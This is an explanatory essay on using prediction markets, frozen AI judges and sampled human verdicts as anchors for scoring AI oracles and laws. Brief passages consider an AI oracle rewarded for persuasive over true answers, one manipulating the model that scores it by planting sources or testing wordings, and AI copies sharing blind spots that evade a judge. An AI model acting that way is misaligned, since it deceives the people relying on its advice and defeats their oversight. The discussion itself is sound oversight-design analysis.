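# Prediction Markets and Public Endorsement Markets as Anchors for AI Oracles and Legislation

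## Prediction markets, AI oracles and anchors

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a later result, so others can read the price as a forecast. Familiar examples cover elections, sport and economic statistics. A lesser-known proposal would use these markets to check advice that the people affected cannot check themselves.

Suppose an AI oracle, meaning an AI system that only answers questions, tells a government that a new housing law will leave people better off. The answer may be right, but it may also contain a mistake that no reader would spot, or training may have rewarded persuasive answers over true ones. Citizens who hear a legislature praise its own bill face much the same problem. They can ask for reasons, but the reasons come from the same source as the claim. In *Futarchy*, a short manifesto for a new form of government, the economist Robin Hanson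 argues that countries keep adopting harmful policies that knowledgeable people had good reason to oppose beforehand. He does not think putting those people in charge would help, since they might then serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts.

Both cases lack an anchor, which is a later result that the system being checked can't control and that someone can use to score its answers. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain has one, because nothing the forecaster says changes whether it rains. There is no ready-made result for the question "Is this law good?", so somebody has to decide in advance what will count as one. There are three main candidates.

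The first is a fixed value function, a rule for scoring outcomes that is set before betting starts. It could be a welfare index written into statute, or an AI model whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) are frozen. Hanson's futarchy, a scheme for choosing policies by betting on their effects, uses a fixed value function. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, perhaps starting from GDP and adding health, leisure, inequality and the environment.

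A judge's verdict could serve the same purpose. Some years later, a person or panel would study what the law did and rule on whether it was good. Careful rulings are expensive, so the judge might rule on only a few randomly chosen questions, and forecasts of the verdict would be used for the rest. The remaining candidate is public approval, measured by survey or vote after people have lived with the law. A market that pays out based on that measurement has no established name, but "public endorsement market" is a fair description.

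The hardest part of the definition to meet is that an anchor must be outside the system's control. An AI oracle that can persuade the judge to rule its way has no anchor, even if the verdict comes much later.

### Reading a price as a probability

The basic instrument is the binary contract, which pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes one on Kalshi, a federally licensed American prediction market. On 7 May 2025, six days before the official figure came out, a contract paying $1 if consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3 per cent in April cost 32 cents, and the opposite contract cost 72 cents.

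A trader who puts the chance at 40 per cent expects to receive 40 cents on average from the first contract, and so to gain 8 cents by buying it at 32. Such purchases push the price up, while traders who think the event less likely push it down by buying the other contract. The price settles where these pressures balance, which is the case for treating it as a probability. That probability can be a range rather than a single number. The two prices in the inflation market added up to $1.04 because the highest bid for "yes" was only 28 cents, so the market's estimate lay between 28 and 32 per cent.

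The price at which the two sides balance need not equal the traders' average belief. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, analysed a market in which every trader stakes their whole budget on whichever side looks favourable. At a price of 0.75, a "yes" contract costs three times as much as a "no" contract, so the "yes" side needs three times the money to buy an equal number. If wealth and opinion are unrelated, three quarters of the traders must therefore think the event is more than 75 per cent likely. The average belief across all traders could be anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.94. In general, it lies between p² and 2p − p², where p is the price.

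Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) base their reply to Manski, *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, on the fact that real traders rarely bet everything. Most people are risk averse, meaning they prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. Such traders stake more the further the price is from their own estimate. Under logarithmic utility, a standard form of risk aversion, the stake is exactly proportional to that gap. The price then equals the traders' mean belief, or the mean weighted by wealth if rich and poor traders disagree. For other forms, Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated that the price usually stays within about a percentage point of the mean when opinions are moderately spread. The error grows when opinions differ widely or the price is near 0 or 1, so the reply seems to answer Manski well for ordinary prices but less well for a contract at 2 cents.

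Risk aversion also affects prices because people buy contracts as insurance, a motive that Wolfers and Zitzewitz leave out of their model. Chen and Pennock (2012), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, show that the price at which a risk-averse person would either buy or sell is that person's belief, weighted by how much an extra dollar is worth to them in each outcome. A builder who would be ruined by a housing law might think it has only a 30 per cent chance of passing, yet pay 40 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it does, because the builder would need the money more in that case. Markets on legislation are likely to attract people with this motive.

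Fees do less damage, at least in theory. *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) adds a flat fee per contract to a model in which the price would otherwise equal the true probability. Traders whose beliefs differ from the price by less than the fee drop out, and because beliefs in the model are right on average, these are the best-informed traders. Even so, with a one-cent fee the price stays close to the true probability over most of the range. It falls towards 15 per cent below only for the longest shots (a contract worth 2 cents would trade at about 1.7). Kalshi's fee, 7 cents times p(1 − p), is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract and almost nothing on a very cheap one, and Whelan found that it distorts prices less than the flat fee.

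The most serious problem for anyone who wants to bet on laws is the long wait for a payout. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a trader who believes a contract priced at 50 cents is worth 60. A 10-cent gain is excellent if the market pays tomorrow. If it pays in five years, a bond yielding 4 per cent a year earns more at much lower risk, so the trader stays away and the price remains wrong. At a price of 20 cents, betting on the event ties up 20 cents and betting against it ties up 80, so traders who think the price is too high have more reason to leave, and prices drift towards 50 per cent.

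Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, model the price as probability × discount, where the discount lowers the price more the longer traders must wait to be paid. They cite a contract on Polymarket, a large blockchain-based platform, that paid $1 if Jesus Christ did not return in 2025. It traded at around 96 cents for months. Few traders can have believed that the Second Coming had a 4 per cent chance of happening that year; the 4 cents was roughly the return they required for tying up 96 cents for a year. Near-certain contracts on Polymarket tended to be more underpriced when the wait was longer, and correcting for the discount removed between 48 and 88 per cent of this tendency. The range is wide because the result depends on how the discount is estimated, and any real doubt among traders would make the discount look larger than it is.

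Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on some or all open positions. Maresca tested this remedy in simulated markets with language models as traders, and found that interest removed about 83 per cent of the accuracy lost by moving from a four-day to a two-year horizon. The loss without interest was small, a bias of 0.72 percentage points, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points he cites from an earlier study of human traders. Part of the difference may arise because traders in real markets also have less information about distant events, and language models may trade more sensibly than people do. For a law whose effects take ten years to appear, the evidence for the direction of the bias is stronger than the evidence for its size.

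Very short horizons are also a problem. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026), a study of sports contracts, found that prices behave like probabilities in the middle of a contract's life but stop doing so in its final minutes.

### Paying one forecaster to be honest

A market needs at least two people willing to take opposite sides. If only one person knows something about a proposed law, and everyone else is aware of their own ignorance, nobody will trade with that person, so the price never reflects what that person knows. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls this the thin market problem.

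A scoring rule gets round it by paying a single forecaster according to a formula that compares the stated probability with the result. The formula needs care. Suppose the pay is simply the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes 70 per cent and reports r can expect 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r, which is largest at r = 1. The rule rewards false certainty. A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting maximises expected pay, and the logarithmic rule does this:

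pay = a + b·ln(r)

Here r is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, b sets the size of the stakes, and a is a constant that can keep typical payments above zero. The same forecaster now expects a + b[0.7·ln(r) + 0.3·ln(1 − r)]. Its slope, b[0.7/r − 0.3/(1 − r)], is zero only at r = 0.7, so the honest report gives the highest expected payment. An overconfident forecaster can lose a lot. With b = 100, a forecaster who gave 1 per cent to something that then happened receives about 460 less than a, and the penalty grows without limit as the report approaches zero.

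All this assumes a forecaster who cares about average pay and has no other stake in the result. A sponsor who consults five forecasters also gets five separate numbers, and Hanson notes that the literature on combining opinions by formula is mostly discouraging. Markets do combine opinions, and he wanted a mechanism that would act as a scoring rule with one participant and as a market with many.

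### Hanson's market maker

His solution is for forecasters to share one scoring rule in sequence. There is always a current probability, which anyone may replace. Once the result is in, each forecaster receives the score of their own probability and pays the score of the one they replaced, so they earn only the improvement in score.

In practice this takes the form of an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and will always trade. Chen and Pennock describe the version that is easiest to build. The program keeps count of the shares it has sold, x on "yes" and y on "no", and computes

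C = b·ln(e^(x/b) + e^(y/b))

A trader who changes the counts pays the new C minus the old C. For a very small purchase of "yes", the price per share is e^(x/b) / (e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)). *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers for combined bets, gives the formula for any number of outcomes. Each purchase raises the price of the next share. When the result is known, every winning share pays $1.

Take b = 100 and no shares sold. Both sides stand at 0.5 and C is 69.3. A trader who believes that the true chance is 0.8 buys "yes" until the price reaches 0.8. This takes 138.6 shares and lifts C to 160.9, so the trader pays $91.6, about 66 cents a share. If the event happens, the shares pay $138.6 and the trader is $47.0 ahead. If not, the $91.6 is gone. Stopping early or going too far would have been worse:

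| Price after the purchase | Shares bought | Cost, lost if the event fails | Gain if the event happens | Expected profit at a belief of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 84.7 | $51.1 | $33.6 | $16.7 |
| 0.8 | 138.6 | $91.6 | $47.0 | $19.3 |
| 0.9 | 219.7 | $160.9 | $58.8 | $14.8 |

*A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) gives a shortcut for calculating these gains. A trader's profit is b·ln(new probability ÷ old probability), using the probabilities of the outcome that occurs. This equals the trader's score under the logarithmic scoring rule minus the previous forecaster's score, so traders maximize their expected profit by moving the price to their true belief.

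Suppose a second trader then pushes the price from 0.8 down to 0.6. If the event happens, this trader loses $28.8, and the sponsor who funds the market loses 47.0 − 28.8, or $18.2. A single move from 0.5 to 0.6 would have cost the sponsor the same amount. Only the first and last prices matter to the sponsor, however many people trade. The worst case is a final price of 1 on an event that happens, which costs the sponsor 100·ln(2), or $69.3. With N possible outcomes and equal starting prices, the sponsor can lose at most b·ln(N).

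That loss is what the sponsor pays for the information. It also gives informed people a reason to trade. In an unsubsidised market, one trader's gain is another's loss, so a sensible person should be wary of anyone eager to bet. A larger b makes the price harder to move and raises the sponsor's maximum loss in proportion. At b = 1,000, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.8 costs a trader $916, and the sponsor risks losing up to $693.

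### Resolution, refunds and the word "oracle"

Bets pay out only after a resolver, which can be a person, vote, program or AI model, rules on what happened. This ruling is called the resolution. Hanson assumes variables whose values people can verify afterwards "with little controversy". Inflation figures come close to that standard, but "the law improved lives" does not, which is why the choice of anchor matters so much.

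Blockchain writers call the resolver an "oracle". A program on a blockchain cannot observe the world, so some outside mechanism has to report the result to it. On Polymarket, as Gebele and Matthes describe it, anyone may propose an outcome, which becomes final if nobody disputes it within two hours. A dispute can go to a vote. An AI oracle, by contrast, gives the answers that are later scored against the resolution. An AI model could do either job, but a model that did both would be scoring its own answers. Using the same name for both jobs makes that easy to miss, so "oracle" on its own is best kept for the AI system that answers questions.

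Evaluating a proposed law requires a forecast of what would follow if it passed. A conditional market provides this by refunding trades if the law fails, an arrangement Hanson calls "called-off bets". Suppose a contract pays $1 if rents fall within three years, and every trade is void unless the housing law passes. A buyer at 60 cents gets the 60 cents back if the law fails. If it passes, the buyer gains 40 cents or loses 60, so the bet breaks even on average when the chance of falling rents, given the law, is 60 per cent. The chance of the law passing affects how often the bet counts, but not the fair price. A second market can run the same contract with trades void if the law passes. Prices of 60 cents in the first market and 50 cents in the second would mean that traders think falling rents are ten percentage points likelier with the law than without it.

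The market maker can run such bets too. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) builds them by exchanging contracts that pay if the law passes and rents fall for contracts that pay if the law passes and rents do not fall. If the law fails, neither contract pays. He also proves that under the logarithmic rule such a bet does not change the estimated chance of the law passing, and that no other scoring rule has this property when there are three or more possible outcomes.

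Refunds make the markets less useful as anchors, because only one of the two ever resolves. If the legislature rejects the law, everyone who bet on its effects gets their money back, including traders who were badly wrong, and the forecast that contributed to the rejection can never be checked against an outcome.

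## Betting on a value function fixed in advance

With a value function fixed in advance, traders bet on the score that a formula will produce from later measurements of how a country is doing. Some years later, an agency collects the measurements, anyone can calculate the score, and the bets pay out accordingly. Nobody has to decide at that stage whether a law was good, because whoever wrote the formula already decided what counts as good.

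Traders in such a market may not know what will happen to incomes or health. Even if they know every measurement, they may not know the score, because working it out takes time or money. The middle digit of the product of two fifty-digit numbers, for example, is already determined, but few people can say offhand what it is. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, call doubt about the world "statistical" and doubt about a computation "logical or algorithmic". An ordinary prediction market can handle either, as long as the answer comes out at a fixed time. If the formula is a weighted sum of income and health, traders can compute it with a calculator, so they are betting only on the world. If the formula is a large AI model that reads thousands of documents, they also have to guess what score the model will produce.

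### Hanson's GDP+

Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, works through thirty-three design issues for futarchy and calls its welfare measure GDP+. He thinks such a measure is feasible because uncertainty about individuals tends to cancel out in large groups. For example, he thinks it would be hard to tell a random Ethiopian what to eat for lunch, but fairly clear that Swedes are on average more satisfied with their lives than Ethiopians. He also argues that since economists already recommend policies because statistical studies link them to higher GDP, they should be willing to accept similar recommendations based on market forecasts of GDP.

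In an essay for the Cato Institute, Hanson proposes starting with a discounted sum of future real GDP, meaning inflation-adjusted output with later years counting for less. The legislature would fund an agency to collect the statistics, and could later pass bills to add other factors, even artistic achievement. It would also have to decide whose welfare counts. As an example, Hanson suggests a weight of 10 per cent for anyone in the world, and 50 per cent for allies, possible children, and likely immigrants and emigrants.

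Governments could build on existing measures. The Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income, has already influenced developing economies, according to an article from the IMF (2021). The article proposes a broader measure built from survey answers about many aspects of people's lives. It advises against relying on a single question about life satisfaction, on the view that this gives as partial a picture as GDP does.

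The power to amend the measure complicates long-term bets. Suppose a trader bets in 2026 on a score due in 2046. If the bet settles on the 2026 formula, later legislators can't interfere with it, but the priorities of 2026 stay in use for twenty years. If it settles on whatever formula is in force in 2046, traders have to forecast future votes as well as the effects of the law, and the function isn't fixed in advance.

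Each contract would pay GDP+ units of an asset that people are happy to hold for decades, such as a share in a broad stock index fund, rather than dollars. In Hanson's example, a score of 0.127 entitles the holder to 0.127 of a share. This solves much of the long-wait problem, since the money earns the stock market's return in the meantime, but it slightly distorts prices. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In the good one GDP+ is 0.15 and a share is worth $200, and in the bad one GDP+ is 0.10 and a share is worth $100. The average score is 0.125, yet a trader who cares only about average dollars would pay 0.133 shares for the contract, because the larger payout arrives when shares are worth more. Inflation-indexed government bonds, which Hanson also suggests, would largely avoid this distortion.

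The long wait for a final score is harder to fix. Hanson's *Hewitt on Futarchy* quotes a critic, Paul Hewitt, who doubted that traders could forecast GDP+ when a decision is made if the score depends on 20 or more years of future statistics. Even a 20-year wait would leave out much of the score, since about 55 per cent of a discounted sum comes after year 20 if output is steady and the discount rate is 3 per cent a year. An agency could settle the bets at year 20, but the score would then miss most of the harm from a law that slowly drains the groundwater. Hanson generally argues that markets need only do better than other institutions facing the same question, not be accurate in absolute terms. That is a reasonable standard, but a forecast can meet it and still be too inaccurate to show which of two housing laws is better.

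A national index such as GDP+ would also be too noisy to show the effects of small policies, such as building a new stadium. Hanson suggests that a general law could base such decisions on a narrower measure, such as regional welfare or the stadium's profits. Defence decisions could depend on the chance of deterring or winning a war. Traders can forecast a policy's effect on these narrower measures, but the measures leave more out.

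### A frozen AI model as the scorer

An AI model could replace the formula. Fixing its weights, prompt and input documents in effect defines a function, although one far too complicated to read.

*How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, makes one proposal of this kind. The creator of a contract would name the exact model version, prompt and permitted information sources, and commit them to a blockchain before trading starts. Traders could inspect the arrangement and stay away if they dislike it. At resolution, the named model would run with the named prompt, and its output would decide who gets paid. The crypto arm of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain companies, published the piece. Hall works with the firm's research lab and advises technology companies and blockchain protocols.

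Hall has factual disputes in mind, such as the one over Venezuela's presidential election. Traders staked more than $6 million on the election and then disagreed about what the rules meant. The government had declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. Scoring a law would be much harder for the model. The prompt would have to define what makes a society better off, and the model would fill any gaps with whatever it had learned in training.

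Language models make a lot of mistakes even on factual questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a Yale thesis (Kota, 2026), tested three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions. The questions had all closed since May 2025, a date chosen to fall after the models' training. Each model received the same search results, with up to ten sources, and had to answer yes or no. Kota compared single models with groups that voted independently and groups whose members read each other's reasoning and could change their answers before voting.

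| Arrangement | Correct rulings |
|---|---|
| Best single model (DeepSeek V3) | 82.4% |
| Majority vote of three models | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after debate | 76.1% |

Answering "no" every time would have scored 59 per cent. Voting added little because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77 per cent of the time. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote would have reached about 91 per cent.

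Kota attributes the poor result of debate to confident but mistaken models persuading the others to abandon correct answers. His own counts make this doubtful. The models changed their answers only 88 times, 45 times for the worse and 43 for the better, which can't explain 81 extra wrong rulings. When all three models agreed before the debate, they were right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for unanimous answers in the voting version. Something else, perhaps a difference in the prompts, had lowered accuracy before the debate began.

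Persuasion is one of five kinds of failure that Kota identifies. The others are easier to see in his examples. In one case, the search found ten articles listing hosts of *Saturday Night Live*, but none mentioned Glen Powell, so all three models wrongly ruled that he had not hosted. The models also mishandled time when asked whether the S&P 500 had passed a certain level in 2025. They received only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and took the lack of a reported crossing as proof that there had been none. Another contract concerned a word in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album, but one model made up its own question about whether a person called Star performed on the album.

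The remaining kind of error is a bias that all the models share. Kota's example is a contract on whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The models found estimates adding up to about $825 billion, but all three ruled "no" because no source confirmed that a bill had been signed. Since they all agreed, a vote among them could not have corrected the ruling.

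Accuracy also depended on the subject. The weighted vote got 93 per cent of sports questions right, 79 per cent of political ones and 67 per cent of economic ones, although there were just 21 economic questions. When the models agreed and were highly confident, which happened on 47 per cent of questions, they were right 98 per cent of the time. Kota would send the other 53 per cent of questions to people. Because he chose the confidence threshold using the same set of questions, accuracy would probably be a little lower on new ones.

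These figures are weak evidence about the best current systems. All three models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and it isn't clear which OpenAI model Kota used, since he names GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. A stronger model would probably read dates and contract terms better. It would still lack any fact that the search had missed, though it could answer "don't know" if the rules allowed that, which Kota's did not. Kota could also check the models' answers against Kalshi's own rulings, but there is no such answer key for how much a housing law improved people's lives.

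If a model is frozen before betting starts, nobody can bribe it afterwards, and a government that dislikes its score can't retrain it. Hall adds that the model only has to be predictable, not perfect, because traders can allow for its predictable errors. This may make the market fair to traders, but it is a poor defence of using the model as an anchor. If the model overrates laws that come with long official reports, traders will forecast high scores for those laws, and everyone who relies on the market price will be relying on the model's mistake.

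A frozen model also reads fresh documents, which other people can tamper with. Hall accepts that someone could plant stories in the sources named in a prompt. He mentions a contract about territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the outcome. Kota did not test planted sources, but his three models shared one set of search results, so a single convincing fake could have led all three to the wrong answer. Open weights may help an attacker, who can try thousands of wordings in private until one gets the desired score. An AI oracle could do the same if it could identify the model that would score its answers.

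A prompt can be ambiguous even when its wording is fixed. "Did living standards improve?" could refer to average income or to the income of the poorest tenth. Traders can run the frozen model to find out which meaning it uses, but the voters who approved the prompt may have meant the other.

A model frozen in 2026 and run in 2046 would also have to use the standards of 2026 to assess jobs, prices and institutions absent from its training data. If its owner keeps the weights private and shuts down the service, nobody can run it. Hall would leave people to decide which models to trust and when to update the defaults. If those decisions could affect open contracts, the value function would no longer be fixed.

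### Accurate forecasts of a bad score

Whether the score comes from a statute or an AI model, the market pays traders for predicting it. They have no reason to ask whether it measures the right thing. Suppose that a legislature must choose between two policies, and that traders know exactly what each would do to income and health:

| Policy | Income | Health | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Score with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
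|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| B | +1 | +3 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

If the legislature has given income a weight of 0.8, the market will favour policy A. A trader who thinks health deserves more weight might bid the price of B up to 2.2, but the contract will pay only 1.4 and the trader will lose the difference. Suppose that people would have chosen weights of 0.4 for income and 0.6 for health if they had thought carefully. By that standard, A scores 1.8 points lower than B. A coin toss would fall short of B by only 0.9 points on average, so in this case choosing by the market's perfect forecasts is worse than choosing at random.

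The ranking changes when the weight on income passes 0.625. A legislature that wanted 0.6 but enacted 0.65 would get the wrong policy, but the loss would be only 0.2 points. The loss would be large only if the weights were far off or the policies had much bigger side effects than these.

Hanson accepts that a legislature might define GDP+ badly. Michael Abramowicz, a law professor, would rather bet on the verdicts of later evaluators. Their debate was partly about whether legislators would do more damage in writing the formula than evaluators would in judging policies. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Abramowicz says that nobody can know this in advance.

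Peter McCluskey, an early correspondent, objected to concentrating so much power in a few weights, which the average person would struggle to think about in numbers. Hanson replied that he didn't really understand the concern, and that voting on a common objective would satisfy people's wish to take part in government. The concern seems serious, given how much would depend on a number like 0.625.

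McCluskey also suggested a remedy, which Hanson describes in a footnote. Instead of choosing weights, representatives would select a pool of test choices between hypothetical national outcomes. Private groups would propose welfare functions, and a jury or the legislature would later decide a random sample of the test choices. The official function at any time would be the one speculators expected to match those decisions most often. If one test compared the outcomes of policies A and B above, and the jury preferred B, any function with a weight on income above 0.625 would get that test wrong. This looks like an improvement, because people may find it easier to compare two futures than to pick a weight, but it also makes the value function depend on what a jury will decide later.

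Bad weights do harm even if every measurement is accurate. Goodhart's law describes how the measurements themselves fail, because a measure stops tracking what people care about once they use it as a target. If GDP+ includes hospital waiting times, a law that makes hospitals slower to put patients on the waiting list will raise the score without treating anyone sooner.

Hanson's answer is to make the welfare measure broad. He sees no reason to leave out any factor that contributes substantially to welfare, even if the best available measure of it is noisy. This works if the noise is random, because traders bet on the expected score. A health survey that is equally likely to be two points too high or two points too low doesn't change that expected score.

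It doesn't work for errors that traders can foresee, such as the waiting-list trick. Suppose the true benefits of 100 bills follow a bell curve, and the foreseeable errors in their scores follow an independent bell curve of the same width. On average, half of the highest-scoring bill's lead over the average bill will come from error. If the error curve is twice as wide as the benefit curve, the share rises to four fifths. People who draft bills would have an incentive to look for such errors, and better traders would find them faster.

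Hanson also makes a more modest argument that, although plain GDP leaves out many things, a country that always adopted the best policies for raising it would probably be much richer and happier within a few decades. He may be right about countries with obviously harmful policies. However, the evidence linking GDP to happiness comes from countries where GDP did not decide which laws passed, and Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect the link to weaken once GDP does.

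### Mixing values with beliefs

In a 2007 blog post, *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?*, the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that values and beliefs can be separated as easily as futarchy requires.

Cases that support him are easy to find. A voter may put a low weight on health because she believes that richer countries become healthier anyway. That weight then contains a forecast, and if the forecast is wrong, no trader can earn money by correcting it. People also care about how a government achieves its aims. Someone may oppose torture even if it raises every measure of welfare.

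Legislators could exploit the blurred line between values and beliefs. Hanson complains that tariffs often follow public opinion more closely than expert advice. A legislature that wanted tariffs could add "national self-reliance" to GDP+, measure it by how little the country imports, and give it a large weight. Traders would then correctly forecast that tariffs raise the score, and policy would again follow the voters' belief about tariffs, which the legislature had entered as a value.

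On the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2023, Hanson said that democracy combines both people's values and their information, but combines the information badly. He wants to replace only that part and leave the way voters settle values much as it is. His preference for broad measures also partly answers Cowen, since a legislature could give torture a large negative weight. But in a weighted sum, enough extra income could still outweigh torture, and someone who thinks torture is simply forbidden would reject that trade however large the gain.

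Cowen's objection undermines the hope that betting would keep false beliefs out of policy, because they could still get in through the formula. It doesn't show that futarchy would do worse than existing legislatures, which mix values and beliefs all the time.

### Claims that never resolve

All of these schemes assume that a score will eventually be available, but some claims never produce one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh begin with claims that can resolve in only one direction. A contract on "Bob will die" can pay $1 when he dies. For "Bob is immortal", the holder can receive $1 at once and return it if Bob dies. A harder claim would be "There is a date after which unemployment will stay below 5 per cent for good." Ten years below 5 per cent don't prove it, because unemployment could rise again. If it does, the claim still isn't refuted, because the date may lie ahead.

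Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that checking a claim against the record so far, and adjusting the payout as the record grows, can fail. For example, the claim that some whole number is at least as large as every whole number is false, but every finite check supports it. If we check only the numbers up to 100, then 100 qualifies, and the same happens at any other cutoff. They also prove that if a market has to cover claims with four or more alternating layers of "there is" and "for every", no computable payment scheme will always end up paying correctly.

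The original question could never resolve, so their solution turns the contract into a game, borrowed from the logician Jaakko Hintikka, in which the holder defends the claim and an opponent attacks it. In the unemployment example, the holder names a date, say 2035, and the opponent then names a later one, say 2041. The contract resolves in 2041, paying the holder $1 if unemployment is below 5 per cent that year. Either side may name a finite list of dates instead of one. The price people will pay for the holder's position serves as the price of the claim.

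The proofs concern an idealised market in which the traders are computer programs and trading never stops. In this market, no program can make unlimited profits while keeping its losses bounded, and the price of every claim converges. If some program playing the holder's side can beat every possible program on the other side, the price tends to $1. If the price kept falling below $1, that program could keep buying and winning for ever, which the first result rules out. Likewise, the price tends to zero if some program can always win for the opponent.

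The price therefore reflects whether anyone can defend the claim, which isn't quite the same as whether it is true. A true claim may have no winning strategy that a program could follow, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh don't show where the price of such a claim ends up. They also don't show how quickly prices settle. They warn that finding good moves would cost money in a real market, which could affect what traders pay for each side.

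They leave open a class of claims that matters more for legislation. No future observation will directly reveal whether Bob committed a crime, though the answer helps predict things people can observe, such as whether office supplies go missing after someone hires him. "The law improved people's lives" seems more like the claim about Bob than a claim about unemployment. Specifying dates won't settle it, so either a formula has to define what counts as an improvement or someone has to judge.

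## Betting on a judge who rules on only some questions

If an AI oracle answers thousands of questions a day, no panel could rule on all of them. Sampled judgement reduces the work by having the judge rule on only a few questions and using forecasts of the verdict for the rest. Forecasters have a reason to work on every question as long as they can't tell which ones the judge will take up.

### Paying a judge for her time

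Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, designed a version for two people who disagree. Alice thinks a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty at a reasonable cost, Bob thinks it wouldn't, and each hopes to convince Judy. Judy could work out whom to believe given enough time, but she is busy and doesn't know the subject. So Alice and Bob bet on what Judy would believe after hearing them both. If either refuses to bet, Judy can treat the matter as settled.

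Judy learns more from the odds than from the fact that someone is willing to bet. Suppose Alice and Bob each think they have a two-in-three chance of winning, and each will stake $200 against $100. Judy can take both bets. Whoever loses the argument pays her $200 and she pays the winner $100, so she makes $100 whatever she decides. She then raises the stakes, because either of them might be willing to lose a few cents for a chance to persuade her. As the sums grow, their odds may converge, in which case Judy adopts those odds as her own probability without hearing the arguments. Otherwise, her guaranteed profit eventually becomes large enough to pay for her time, and she hears the case.

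The full argument about the minimum wage may still be too long for Judy, so Christiano lets Alice and Bob bet on parts of it. They might each offer a one-line summary of a study and bet on which summary Judy would find more helpful. If they disagree about that too, they can argue through smaller claims and bet on those. Judy has to read each claim as she would have understood it at the start, so Bob can't call an algorithm "efficient" and then win by explaining that computer scientists use the word in a technical sense.

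In Christiano's main example, Alice and Bob argue about the number of trees in North America. If Bob lies about the total, Alice can ask for separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico, bet against the false one, and divide that region again. Eventually they are arguing about the number of trees on one hill, a question small enough for Judy to settle.

In the last step, Alice and Bob stake "attention points" instead of dollars. Judy gives them a stock of points equal to the total time she is willing to spend, with each point worth about a minute. She steps in when her guaranteed profit in points exceeds the minutes she would need, and anyone who runs out of points can make no more claims. To keep luck from deciding the outcome, Christiano suggests that with N similar claims, nobody should stake more than about 1/√N of the stock on any one of them. With 100 claims, that is a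 tenth of the stock each, so the stakes could add up to ten times the time Judy has, and she would get the benefit of ten hours' judging for every hour she spent.

Judy keeps the gap between Alice's and Bob's odds, so they also have a reason to talk before they involve her. If each expects to win with a probability of 60 per cent, both would do better to look up the facts together first. That saves time when one of them is mistaken. However, they may share a mistake, or both realise that Judy would be fooled by one. Their odds then match, and Judy accepts the number without checking it. This seems a serious weakness for supervising very intelligent machines, the use Christiano had in mind, because two copies of the same AI would probably have many of the same blind spots. If some questions were drawn at random for judging, a judge would at least see some of the claims they agree on.

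### Letting the forecast decide

Abramowicz (2006) points out in *Predictive Decisionmaking* that when an American federal court has to apply unsettled state law, it generally decides by predicting how the state's highest court would rule. He also imagines a state that licenses teenage drivers only if an insurer will cover them cheaply. The insurer pays for their accidents, so it has a good reason to predict their risk accurately.

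His "normative markets" extend this to questions about what a group ought to do. For a housing law, the sponsor would first subsidise a market on whether a later evaluator would approve of it. The market's forecast would decide whether the law passes. An official would then hold a random draw with a 90% chance that all the traders get their money back. Otherwise, the official would pick a member of the community at random, who would have to listen to detailed arguments, then announce and explain the decision he or she would have made. The bets would pay out according to that decision.

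This is a conditional market, but its condition is the random draw, which doesn't depend on whether the law passes. That removes a defect of futarchy, in which the market on the rejected option never resolves. An evaluator can also rule on a rejected housing law, but would have to imagine what it would have done.

Nobody knows in advance who the evaluator will be, so traders have to average over everyone who might be chosen. If they expect 60 per cent of possible evaluators to approve, the price should be about 60 cents. An eccentric evaluator will cost some traders money but can't change the policy, which has already been set according to the price. Abramowicz suggests drawing evaluators from a body something like a judiciary, and perhaps waiting a decade, so that it wouldn't matter if the body were temporarily unbalanced. He doesn't want to replace existing legislatures with this, and thinks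 the forecasts could serve as advice.

Averaging evaluators' judgments removes personal quirks but not errors that most evaluators share. If a glossy official report would win over most of them, traders will factor that into their bets, as they would the biases of a frozen AI model. Traders may also be wrong about the evaluators. Abramowicz thinks bad predictions may be the greatest danger of any such system. If the market price is 60 cents when only 40 per cent of evaluators would approve, a law that most of them would reject will pass, and nine times out of ten there will be no verdict to expose the mistake.

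### Paying for research that nobody may check

Lying doesn't become profitable just because the chance of review is small. Lehmann (2024) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a proper scoring rule stays proper if every payment is multiplied by the same positive number, and that a one-in-ten chance of being paid has the same effect. In his example, people report honestly on whether each of ten studies would replicate, provided there is some chance that someone will repeat at least one of them.

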